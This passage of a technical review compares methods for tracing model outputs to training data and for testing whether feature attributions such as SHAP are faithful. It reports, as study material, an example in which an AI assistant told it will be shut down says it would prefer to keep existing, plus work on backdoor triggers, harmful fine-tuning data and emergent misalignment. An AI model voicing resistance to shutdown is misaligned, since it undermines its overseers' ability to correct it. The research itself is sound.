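Pretraining, a language model's initial training on a huge body of general text, takes so much computation that Chang and colleagues rule out repeating it to check their scores. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues scored only a sample of 5 million documents, because searching all the training text also takes too much computation. They used only about 80 questions at a time, because they had enough computing power for only one pass through the sample and had to hold every question's gradient in memory.

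Ruis and colleagues checked their method against retraining by using fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a pretrained model to a task. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on Wikipedia text, deleted the 300 passages that EK-FAC ranked as most helpful, and fine-tuned it again. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, was 23.05, compared with 22.45 when they chose the deletions by gradient similarity and 22.15 when they chose them at random. In a model with 7 billion parameters, deleting the passages with the highest EK-FAC scores also lowered accuracy on reading comprehension questions more than random deletion did. The scores can therefore identify groups of examples that matter in fine-tuning, but these tests don't show whether they can do so in pretraining, where each passage is one of hundreds of millions.

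Chang and colleagues use a substitute that takes less computation, which they call a tail-patch. They train the finished model for one more step on a single passage and record how much the probability of the output rises. This measures the effect of adding the passage at the end of training, which may differ from the effect of never having included it. It also favours gradient-based scores, because one training step moves the parameters roughly along the passage's gradient, and those scores compare gradients. In the FashionMNIST experiment described earlier, rankings based on one gradient step were almost unrelated to those based on full re-optimization.

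### Why a plausible passage is weak evidence

Researchers who don't retrain the model usually check influence scores by reading the top-ranked passages and judging whether they make sense. Grosse and colleagues did this in 2023 for models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models previously studied with influence functions had 300 million. In one example, a user told an AI assistant that it was about to be shut down, and the assistant replied that it would prefer to keep existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages only shared words with the reply, such as "existing" in a passage about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a science fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay, and the second was about a man dying of thirst in a desert. Grosse and colleagues concluded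 that influence becomes more abstract as models grow.

The difference between the two models' passages is informative because the same procedure produced both sets, but it is not evidence that the desert story caused the reply. Anyone who looks for a common theme in the top few passages out of millions will probably find one. Grosse and colleagues also searched only a fraction of the training text and expect that they missed more influential passages.

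Some passages that look highly relevant have almost no influence. When Grosse and colleagues reversed the order of the key phrases in a passage, its influence fell to nearly zero, although a human reader would learn the same thing from either version.

Keyword search can also find convincing passages. BM25, a standard formula for ranking search results, scores a passage by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. It doesn't use the model, so it would return the same passages for a model that had never seen them. A convincing passage alone therefore doesn't show that the model learned anything from it.

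### Factual questions

Ruis and colleagues studied two versions of Command R, Cohere's language model, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each factual question, they checked whether any of the 500 top-ranked documents contained the answer. At least one did for 55% of the smaller model's questions and 30% of the larger model's. They attribute the difference to the larger model's more obscure questions, such as what year Yale's Beinecke Library opened. They also chose the questions so that each model got half of them wrong. This probably lowered both figures, because the top-ranked documents for a wrong answer are less likely to contain the right one.

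For arithmetic and algebra questions, the answer appeared in the top 500 documents for only 7.4% of questions with the smaller model and never with the larger. The top documents often showed how to do the calculation. For questions asking for the slope of a line through two points, documents with the formula or code for it appeared in the top 100 for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger. Checking only for stated answers would count these documents as failures, even though a method that works for every pair of points is more useful to a model than the answer for one pair.

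Ruis and colleagues also found that a document's influence on one question tended to predict its influence on others that needed the same procedure. This mostly wasn't true of control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning. They acknowledge that their sample may have left out rare documents with much more influence, which is another possible explanation.

Chang and colleagues compared influence scores with BM25 and with Gecko, a model that matches passages by meaning. For each of 5,415 facts, they searched the whole training set of an 8-billion-parameter model. They measured how often the top ten passages included one that supported the fact, and how much a tail-patch on those passages raised the fact's probability.

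| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in probability after a tail-patch |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |
| Gradient dot product | 1.5% | 0.04% |

BM25 was much better at finding text that supports a fact, while TrackStar was better at finding text that raises the probability the model gives to that fact. In a smaller search of Wikipedia sentences, even sentences labelled as stating the fact raised its probability by only 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for TrackStar's choices. The tail-patch gives TrackStar an advantage, as explained above, but the result is also plausible because a model that has already learned a fact well would learn little from one more statement of it.

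Individual cases are harder to interpret. Chang and colleagues' model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and TrackStar's top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have guessed the city from the name. If so, this passage could be closer to the real cause than a biography of the right man. But the top passage for the answer that Cadillac was formed in Detroit was an announcement for a comics podcast, which is probably noise. A reader can guess from a passage whether it influenced the answer, but only changing the training data could confirm it.

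An auditor is more likely to ask about a wrong answer. The model got 1,592 of the facts wrong, and TrackStar found passages that supported the model's answer in 28.5% of those cases. Many of these supported answers were acceptable, such as "actor" for Ricky Gervais's occupation when the benchmark expected "comedian". For most of the other wrong answers, the top passages only partly matched the question, which is consistent with the model guessing from incomplete information.

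### Poor results on fine-tuned models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence scores performed poorly in most settings. They fine-tuned two chat models with 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2 and Mistral. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. They then checked whether the top-ranked training example belonged to the group they expected. They tested gradient similarity and two methods that use the Hessian, LiSSA and DataInf, and compared all three with representation similarity, which measures how alike the model's internal activations are on two texts. These are the results for Llama 2:

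| Expected group | Best influence method | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, when they made up 50% of the data | 95.0% | 97.5% |
| Harmful examples, when they made up 8% of the data | 7.3% | 97.7% |
| Sentences with the same emotion | 33.2% | 88.5% |
| The same grammatical transformation | 39.0% | 100% |
| The same type of maths problem | 99.0% | 100% |
| The same backdoor trigger, out of five | 42.6% | 100% |

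When 8% of the examples were harmful, random picks would have been right 8% of the time, but two of the three influence methods were right less than 1% of the time. A result so far below chance suggests that a few harmless examples topped nearly every list. For a harmful answer about insider trading, LiSSA and gradient similarity both ranked an explanation of linear regression first. One possible reason is that raw scores favour examples with large gradients. When Chang and colleagues scaled each gradient to length 1, the share of facts with a supporting sentence in the top ten rose from 11.4% to 35.8%. Li and colleagues' formula doesn't include this scaling.

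Li and colleagues propose three causes:

- **Approximation error.** With LoRA, they argue, the Hessian has few directions with much curvature, so even light damping reduces the calculation to gradient similarity, as very heavy damping does in general. This fits their results, where the methods that use the Hessian were often no better than the one that doesn't. However, it holds only if damping outweighs the curvature in the directions where the gradients point.
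- **Uncertain convergence.** The accuracy of the influence scores was low and unstable throughout fine-tuning, while representation similarity stayed accurate. This makes it hard to know which checkpoint to use.
- **Parameter changes that don't track behaviour.** Fine-tuning on harmless examples and on harmful ones moved the parameters the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful examples made the model unsafe. Li and colleagues consider this the most fundamental problem.

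The evidence for the third cause is weak. Influence functions multiply the parameters' movement by the test gradient, so the movement's direction matters as well as its length. The two fine-tuned models each moved about 0.13 and ended up about 0.18 apart, which is what you would expect if they had moved at right angles, since √(0.13² + 0.13²) ≈ 0.18. Equally long moves in such different directions can easily affect behaviour differently.

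The tests also assume that the training examples responsible for an output are those from the same group. This is well supported for harmful data. Attacks on Llama 2 succeeded 0.48% of the time after fine-tuning on harmless examples alone and 90.48% after fine-tuning on a mixture that included harmful ones. The assumption is less certain for emotions, because a model might learn to recognize anger partly from examples of sadness. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned new models on the examples selected with each method. Models trained on those selected by representation similarity did better on the emotion and grammar tasks. This shows that the selected examples were good training data for those tasks, but it does not show which examples produced the original model's outputs.

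### Removing the text and retraining

In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues published a test that first established which text was responsible. They trained models of the GPT-2 design on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is little enough text to allow retraining. Their test had four steps:

1. Find and remove the training sentences that contain a particular grammatical pattern or support particular facts.
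2. Train one model on the full text and another on what remains, from the same starting parameters.
3. Keep only the test items that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
4. Score about 5 million sentences for each of these items, and count how many of the top ten are ones that step 1 identified.

Each grammar item paired a correct sentence, such as "The boy hurt himself", with an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt herself". For facts, the incorrect version gave a wrong answer. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct version minus their influence on the incorrect one, to cancel out influence on what the two versions share. The precision figures below are averages for the best influence method in each row.

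| Pattern or fact | Accuracy on full text | Accuracy after removal | Precision in the top ten | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier ("There are few cars") | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% | Worse |
| Words that need a negative ("I'm not playing anymore") | 86.0% | 54.0% | 51% | Worse |
| Word order in questions ("Which girls ran?") | 58.7% | 44.5% | 50% | About equal |
| Reflexives ("The boy hurt himself") | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% | 100% |
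| Facts, public-domain and openly licensed text | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% | Worse |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% | Worse |

All these figures are far above chance for facts, since the sentences removed for all the facts together made up only about 1% of the training sentences. But most of the top ten sentences for a fact did not mention both of its entities, such as Paris and France.

BM25's perfect score on reflexives is weak evidence of its general ability. Subtracting the score for the incorrect sentence cancels every shared word and leaves "himself", and Sindlinger and colleagues had identified reflexive sentences by looking for such words. The same subtraction hurts BM25 on facts. Comparing "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Germany" cancels "Paris", so BM25 ranks any sentence about France as highly as one about both Paris and France. BM25 did substantially better on facts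 when it searched with the correct sentence alone.

Sentences that mention only one of a fact's two entities also tended to get high influence scores. With K-FAC on the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences for a fact mentioned only one entity, and only 19% mentioned both. The method may fail to distinguish frequent mentions of Paris from evidence about its location. Or the model may actually rely on such mentions, because they make "Paris" a more likely answer to any question about a French city.

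The experiment does not fully separate these explanations. For entities with fewer than 30,000 mentions, Sindlinger and colleagues removed sentences that mention either entity alone as well as those that mention both. Some of the lost knowledge may have come from sentences that mention only one entity, but the precision figures count only sentences with both as correct. The 26% and 35% may therefore understate how often the scores found the text responsible for that knowledge.

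Removing the supporting sentences often didn't stop a model from getting the fact right. The model trained on all of Wikipedia got 659 of the tested facts right, and the model trained without the supporting sentences still got 398 of those right. The second model also got 158 facts right that the first had missed. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the removal of competing answers. For example, without Warsaw in the data, a model can correctly name Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. They trained only one model of each kind, each on the text in a different order, so chance differences between training runs may also explain some of the gains and some of the 261 facts lost.

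Many of the grammatical "misses" were related to the pattern. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may help the model with "The boy hurt himself" by linking "boy" with masculine pronouns. A concurrent study by Dai and colleagues, which Sindlinger and colleagues summarize, tested such indirect evidence for 15 grammatical patterns. Removing the most influential sentences that did not contain the pattern lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of sentences at random. Other misses may come from faulty labels. The filter for word order in questions caught only 62% of the relevant sentences in a hand-checked sample, so some sentences that contain the pattern would have been counted as misses.

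Contrasting a correct sentence with an incorrect one was essential for reflexives and for words that need a negative, where precision fell substantially if only the correct sentence was used. An auditor who has only a model's output therefore needs to choose a sensible alternative to compare it with, much as feature attribution needs a baseline.

### Concept Influence: attributing a tendency

People often want to explain a general tendency, such as a model's habit of flattering users, rather than one reply. The influence score for a single flattering reply also reflects its subject, length and wording. Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the loss on that reply with a direction inside the model. If h(x, θ) is the list of activations at some layer for input x, and v is a direction in which they move when the trait is present, the new quantity is

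f(θ) = v · h(x, θ)

The gradient of f, which measures the trait, replaces the test gradient in the influence formula, and the rest of the calculation stays the same. A negative score means that deleting the training example would lower f, so the example strengthened the trait. The direction can come from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect the trait from the activations, or from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, few of which are active at once.

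Kowal and colleagues tested this on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Keyword search helps little here, because the training examples may share no words with the bad behaviour. Concept Influence performed about as well as ordinary influence functions on these tests and on real post-training datasets. Simpler probe-based methods, which Kowal and colleagues show are approximations of Concept Influence, did comparably well and were more than ten times faster.

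The scores depend on how well the direction represents the trait. A probe learns from labelled examples and may miss the trait in text unlike those examples. For example, a probe trained on dangerous medical advice might not respond when the same model starts to sabotage code, and the scores would then point to the wrong data. Checking the probe on fresh examples of the behaviour reduces this risk. Showing that the highest-scoring training examples caused the behaviour still requires removing them and fine-tuning again.

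### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of success. Chang and colleagues counted any passage that supports the fact, which suits keyword search. Sindlinger and colleagues required both entities and searched for the difference between two sentences, which put keyword search at a disadvantage. Neither result shows that one method is better at finding the causes of factual answers.

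Relevant passages are also harder to find among more irrelevant text. When Chang and colleagues mixed the supporting sentences with 300 others per fact, TRAK, another gradient-based method, scored 0.401 on a scale where 1 means a supporting sentence always ranks first. Its score fell to 0.001 when the search covered 19.6 million sentences. Li and colleagues saw a similar decline as harmful examples became rarer. Success on a small, balanced test set is therefore poor evidence that a method will find a few responsible passages in a full training set.

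Fine-tuning alone doesn't explain Li and colleagues' poor results, because Ruis and colleagues also used fine-tuning in their deletion tests and got better results. The two teams used different approximations to the Hessian and asked different questions. Ruis and colleagues deleted tens to thousands of examples and measured the effect on 50 test items together, so errors in individual scores could average out. Li and colleagues looked for the single most influential example for each output, which is harder but is what an auditor with one disputed output needs.

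Results also depend on the task. Influence scores did well on maths problems but poorly on emotions in Li and colleagues' tests, and well on "there" sentences but poorly on reflexives in Sindlinger and colleagues'. Facts are hard to trace because a model can combine many partial clues into an answer, so there may be no small set of responsible passages.

Grosse and colleagues found that the top passages were more abstract for larger models, while Chang and colleagues found that larger models' top passages stated the relevant fact more often. These findings are compatible because a passage can state the answer to a factual question, but there is no such answer for a reply about being shut down. In both cases, the larger model's top passages look more sensible to a human reader, which makes it easier to overlook the need to check them against retraining.

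## Do feature attributions describe what the model does?

Feature attributions describe a model correctly in a limited sense, but they are often a poor guide to how its output would change if a feature changed. SHAP and integrated gradients divide the difference between the output and a baseline output exactly among the features, yet raising a feature with a positive score can lower the output. Researchers have tested whether attributions are faithful to the model by removing features, retraining models and randomizing their parameters. Other things besides faithfulness also affect the results of most of these tests, so the results need careful interpretation.

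### Deletion tests and infidelity

A deletion test checks whether the features with the highest attribution scores matter most to the output. The tester replaces the top-ranked feature with a neutral value, such as the population average, then the next, and records the output after each step. The faster the output falls, the better the attribution performs on the test. A related measure removes each feature separately and correlates the attribution scores with the resulting changes in output.

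These tests mostly depend on how the attribution ranks the features. In the earlier scorecard, removing the missed payment lowers the applicant's score by 6, and removing the high debt lowers it by 7. Any attribution that ranks debt first passes the deletion test, whether it assigns 4 to the missed payment and 5 to the debt, or 1 and 100.

Infidelity also tests the size of the scores. Yeh and colleagues define it as

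INFD(Φ) = E[ (IᵀΦ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ]

Here I is a random change that the tester subtracts from the input x. The product IᵀΦ is the fall in output that the attribution predicts, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual fall. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, so zero is best. For the scorecard:

| Change to the application | Actual fall | Fall predicted by Shapley values (4, 5) | Fall predicted by gradients (6, 7) |
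|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the missed payment | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Remove the high debt | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Remove both | 9 | 9 | 13 |

If the tester removes one feature at a time, the infidelity is 4 for Shapley values and 0 for gradients. If the tester always removes both, it is 0 for Shapley values and 16 for gradients. If removing the first feature, the second, or both is equally likely, the attribution scores with the lowest infidelity are 4.67 and 5.67. These happen to match the scores LIME gave in the earlier example when it used a narrower neighbourhood.

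Yeh and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Gradients minimize infidelity for tiny changes to single features, and Shapley values minimize it when the tester removes random sets of features with KernelSHAP's weights. If the only change is replacing the whole input with the baseline, every complete attribution is optimal. An infidelity score therefore means little unless the tester reports which changes it covers.

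### Inputs the model never saw

Deletion tests often query the model on inputs unlike anything in its training data. For example, setting an applicant's income to the population average while keeping a very large mortgage may produce a kind of applicant no bank has ever lent to. If the output then changes a lot, income may have mattered, or the model may behave erratically on unusual applications.

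Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much unfamiliar inputs can reduce a network's accuracy. Their image network classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new networks trained on photographs altered the same way reached 63.53%. The altered photographs still contained most of the information needed to classify them, so the original network failed mainly because they were unfamiliar.

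RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) is a test for attribution methods. The tester computes attributions for every training and test image, replaces the highest-scoring pixels in each, and trains new networks from scratch on the altered images. The lower the new networks' accuracy, the better the attribution method does on the test.

Hooker and colleagues first tried ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, of which only 4 were informative. They used the worst possible ranking, with the useless features first. In an ordinary deletion test, accuracy fell quickly, which made this ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all the useless features, 75% of the total, had been removed and the informative ones began to go.

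On three large sets of photographs, gradients and integrated gradients did no better than choosing pixels at random. Two methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, clearly beat random choice. Both add noise to many copies of the image and combine the resulting attributions. SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares, and VarGrad takes their variance.

ROAR has its own weakness, because it tests a different model from the one that produced the attributions. Suppose the bank's data list each applicant's debt in both dollars and euros, and its model uses only the dollar figure. A faithful attribution gives all the credit to the dollar figure. If the tester removes that figure and retrains the model, the new model uses euros and is just as accurate, so ROAR counts the faithful attribution as a failure. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is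 removed, and they remove increasing shares of the features to look for a sudden drop.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that ROAR has a second weakness, giving better scores to attributions that remove solid blocks of an image. They removed half of each image in a set of bird photographs without using a model to choose the pixels. After retraining, accuracy was 71% when they had removed scattered random pixels and 28% when they had removed one random rectangle. Blurring an attribution map makes it more block-like but cannot add information about the model, because the blur uses only the map. Yet blurring improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and in 78 of 81 with ROAD, a later variant designed to reduce such distortions.

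An example from the same paper shows why a better ROAR result doesn't necessarily mean a more faithful attribution. The inputs are two coin flips, and the correct label is the first one. Some models rely on the first flip and others on the second. When a model relies on the second flip, a faithful attribution identifies that flip, and removing it leaves the label easy to predict. An attribution that always identifies the first flip gets a better ROAR result, because removing that flip always removes the information needed to predict the label. ROAR therefore favors attributions that identify features informative about the label, even if the model doesn't use them.

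ROAR also evaluates a method's average performance over a whole dataset, so an auditor cannot use it to check whether the explanation for one refused applicant is right.

### Scrambling the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a more basic requirement. If an explanation describes a model, it should change when the model does. They tested this on saliency maps, which are feature attributions drawn as pictures, in two ways:

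- **Parameter randomization:** replace the network's trained parameters with random ones, starting from the output layer and working down, and compare the maps before and after.
- **Label randomization:** shuffle the training labels, train a second network until it has memorized more than 95% of them, and compare its maps with those of the properly trained network.

Plain gradients passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to find the important regions of an image. Guided backpropagation failed. It discards negative signals as it passes gradients back through the network, and its maps hardly changed even when all the parameters were random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird was still visible after many layers had been randomized, but the rank correlation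 between the signed scores before and after randomization fell to about zero almost immediately. Someone who judged the maps by eye could have accepted an explanation of a network with random parameters.

The tests became popular, but a method can fail them for reasons other than ignoring the model. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) points out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its picture. A trained network and a random one may both respond to the digit, so a good method could produce similar maps for both. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the correct maps would differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation now passed, highlighting the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one. Plain gradients also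 passed.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, identified two further problems. Maps score better on these tests the more they change, and random noise changes more than any useful explanation. Randomizing only the upper layers also leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers filter out the surface of a lake, the output cannot depend on it whatever the upper layers do, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomization. In their occlusion tests, which cover parts of the image with a blurred copy, guided backpropagation did substantially better than plain gradients, although it does worse than them under randomization.

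These critics accept that an explanation should depend on the model, and one that stays exactly the same for very different models is still suspect. But the tests are a poor way to rank methods, and passing them is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, since noise passes easily.

### A positive score for a feature that lowers the output

Suppose a model has one feature x, between 0 and 1, and its output is f(x) = 4x(1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0. With a baseline of 0, completeness requires the attribution to x to equal f(x) − f(0), so SHAP and integrated gradients must agree.

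| x | Attribution | Slope of the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | +0.75 | −2 |
| 1 | 0 | −4 |

The attributions at x = 0.75 and x = 1 are correct comparisons with the baseline, but they don't describe how the model behaves near those inputs. At x = 0.75, the attribution is positive, but lowering x to 0.65 raises the output from 0.75 to 0.91. At x = 1, the attribution is zero, but x still affects the output there, since lowering it to 0.9 raises the output from 0 to 0.36.

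No other way of interpreting the attribution fixes this, because the model h(x) = x also has an attribution of +0.75 at x = 0.75, and its output rises with x. Someone who sees only the attribution cannot tell which of the two models produced it.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem affects every complete and linear method, including SHAP and integrated gradients. They set it up as a hypothesis test. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a small increase in one feature would raise the output (the null hypothesis) or lower it (the alternative). The auditor sees only the attribution φ and rejects the null hypothesis with probability h(φ), where h can be any rule. The test has two measures of success:

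- **Specificity** is the lowest probability of correctly keeping the null hypothesis, across all models for which it is true.
- **Sensitivity** is the lowest probability of correctly rejecting it, across all models for which the alternative is true.

The theorem states that, for any rule h,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss already achieves 0.5 for both. No rule based on the attributions can guarantee a better trade-off than guessing.

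The proof extends the comparison of f and h. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution, one can construct a model with both by adjusting its outputs elsewhere. Those outputs affect the comparison with the baseline but not the behaviour near the input. Two models can therefore have opposite behaviour near the input and the same attribution φ. The auditor's rule rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability h(φ) for both, so its specificity is at most 1 − h(φ) and its sensitivity is at most h(φ). Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because in a model that adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get alone.

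The theorem depends on three assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around the input, and the baseline includes values outside the small range the auditor is asking about.
- The possible models include ones that behave in any chosen way near the input and follow straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this, but linear models do not, and attributions do reveal how a linear model responds.
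- The auditor has no other information that rules out some of the models.

The theorem does not apply to the scorecard, whose two inputs are each 0 or 1. It also doesn't cover plain gradients or LIME, which are not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient always detects whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change, although it can mislead about larger ones.

### How much does the theorem matter in practice?

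The theorem concerns the worst case, so a rule fails if it is wrong about a single model in a huge class, and ordinary training might never produce that model. Bilodeau and colleagues first address this limitation with a very simple class of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, with a suitable baseline distribution, the attribution has the wrong sign for between 25% and 50% of the models.

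They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten neural networks for each. For 20 test examples per dataset, they moved individual features up or down by as much as 10% of their range and recorded how the model's output changed. They then tested whether the attributions could be used to predict the direction of the change and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. For anyone using ordinary neural networks, these results are more worrying than the theorem because the models were not specially constructed.

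A second reply is that attributions serve a different purpose. SHAP divides the gap between the model's output for this applicant and a baseline, and it does so correctly even if the output would respond to a small change differently than the attributions suggest. This is a good defence of the methods, but many people use them to predict how the output would respond to changes. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment.

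Anyone who can query the model can often answer the original question directly. To find out what would happen if the missed payment disappeared from the application, the auditor can remove it and run the model again. For a continuous feature, the auditor can try several values. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a model whose output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the feature. If the output changes by at least ε somewhere within a distance δ, their formula for the chance that n random queries detect this is

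1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries are enough for a 92% chance. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a chance above 90% takes about 20,000 queries. That is still practical for most tabular models.

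### Can SHAP rank an irrelevant feature first?

Huang and Marques-Silva make a different objection in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. They prove that Shapley values can give more credit to an irrelevant feature than to a relevant one.

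For example, a small loan model might give a risk score of 1 to every applicant with a guarantor. Without a guarantor, an applicant scores 0 with a long credit history and 4 with a short one. If all four combinations are equally common, the average score is 1.5. An applicant with a guarantor and a long history scores 1. Having a guarantor is enough to determine that score, so credit history is irrelevant in this sense.

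A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. Adding the guarantor first lowers the expected score from 1.5 to 1, and adding the history then changes nothing. Adding the history first lowers the expected score from 1.5 to 0.5, and adding the guarantor then raises it to 1. The guarantor's contributions of −0.5 and +0.5 average to 0, and the history's contributions of 0 and −1 average to −0.5. SHAP therefore attributes the whole change to the history, which makes no difference once the guarantor is present.

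A defender of SHAP can reply that these values correctly measure how much a feature moves the score away from an average, which is a separate question from whether the feature helps to guarantee the score. Having a guarantor lowers the expected score relative to the average applicant but raises it relative to other people with long histories, and the two effects cancel. The counterexamples also show only that such models exist, not how often they occur in practice.

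That reply limits what users can infer from SHAP. Auditors cannot safely ignore a feature because its value is zero, or conclude from a large value that changing the feature would change this applicant's score. A method that looks for sufficient conditions, such as Anchors, is better suited to finding which facts were enough for a refusal.

### Recent measurements

Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, compared LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets. Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time with its average and uses the change in output as the score. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression, a random forest and a boosted-tree model. They explained up to five cases per class that all three models got right, and up to five that all three got wrong.

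Their main faithfulness measure is the correlation between the attribution scores and the changes in output when features are perturbed, so 1 is best. The table gives the range of average results across ten groups of models, sorted by predictive performance.

| Method | Cases all models got right | Cases all models got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.81 to 0.94 | 0.79 to 0.99 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.21 to 0.53 |
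| LIME | −0.08 to 0.28 | −0.10 to 0.50 |

Ablation's high scores are weak evidence that it explains models better. Pereira and colleagues note that ablation and the measure use similar perturbations, so ablation is almost guaranteed to score well. On a second measure, which removes features in order of importance, the three methods' averages were within 0.05 of one another in every group. LIME's poor results may be partly due to its settings. Pereira and colleagues used a narrow neighbourhood and only 200 altered copies per explanation, although the datasets had 93 features on average and one had 1,776.

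The models' predictive performance was largely unrelated to how faithful the explanations were, so an auditor can't assume that a model with good test results will also have faithful explanations.

A faithfulness score is also hard to interpret without knowing what random attributions would score. In *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026), random attributions scored between 0.56 and 0.65 on three artificial datasets, while LIME and SHAP scored between 0.62 and 0.86. On one dataset, SHAP's 0.62 was barely above the random score of 0.56. Scores also vary between datasets. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses a rank correlation on which random attributions score about zero. SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71 on Californian house prices, but only 0.29 and 0.31 on wine quality.

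In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested SHAP on features inside a language model. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations at one layer of GPT-2 Small into 32,768 features, and trained probes to predict from these features whether a film review was positive. SHAP gave each feature a score for its contribution to the probe's prediction. They then changed 116 features one at a time in the language model and measured how much each change raised the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word.

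Averaged over many reviews, SHAP scores correlated with the size of these effects at 0.26 to 0.28, and did not correlate significantly with their direction. In the more complex of the two probes, SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method correlated much more strongly with one another, at 0.42 to 0.80. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them identifies causes correctly.

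The averaging probably explains part of the failure on direction. For the simpler, linear probe, a feature's average SHAP score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its mean activation in the test reviews and in the background reviews. Both sets were random samples from the same collection, so the sign of that difference is largely due to chance. The probe's weights alone had a correlation of 0.41 with direction. SHAP scores for individual reviews did better than the averages, but their correlations with direction were still only 0.09 to 0.14 among active features.

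Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited reviews so that they knew what had changed. When they added a clause that expressed a sentiment, SHAP was fairly good at identifying the features whose activation had changed, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted the one word that expressed a sentiment, SHAP scored 0.52. SHAP may be worse at showing that a prediction depends on something missing from the input, which could matter to an applicant refused for having no credit history.

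SHAP explained the probe, while the interventions tested the language model, so the low correlations are not purely a failure of SHAP. A feature can help a probe recognize a positive review even if the language model doesn't use it to choose the next word. SHAP could then be faithful to the probe but give little information about the language model.

A similar mismatch complicates *Explainability in machine learning*, an analysis by Cickovic and Serafino, two members of the Bank of England's staff. They generated artificial datasets with 50,000 rows and 50 features, in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. They fitted four kinds of model, ranked the features with SHAP, LIME and two other methods, and compared the ten most important features with the true order of the weights. They repeated this 500 times. When the features were independent, the rank correlations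 were close to 1. When the features were correlated, with a median correlation of only about 0.2, the rank correlations typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some were negative.

Cickovic and Serafino conclude that attribution methods become unreliable under realistic conditions. But they compared the attribution rankings with the weights that generated the data, and a fitted model may have learned something different. If loan amount determines defaults but the model relies on the closely related monthly repayment, an attribution that names the repayment describes the model correctly but is wrong about the cause of defaults. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against using attributions to learn about the world than against using them to describe a model. Cickovic and Serafino suggest reporting one score for each group of related features, which would avoid dividing credit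 between loan amount and repayment. They also suggest testing how specific "what if" changes to the inputs affect the output.

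## Do explanations stay the same when nothing relevant has changed?

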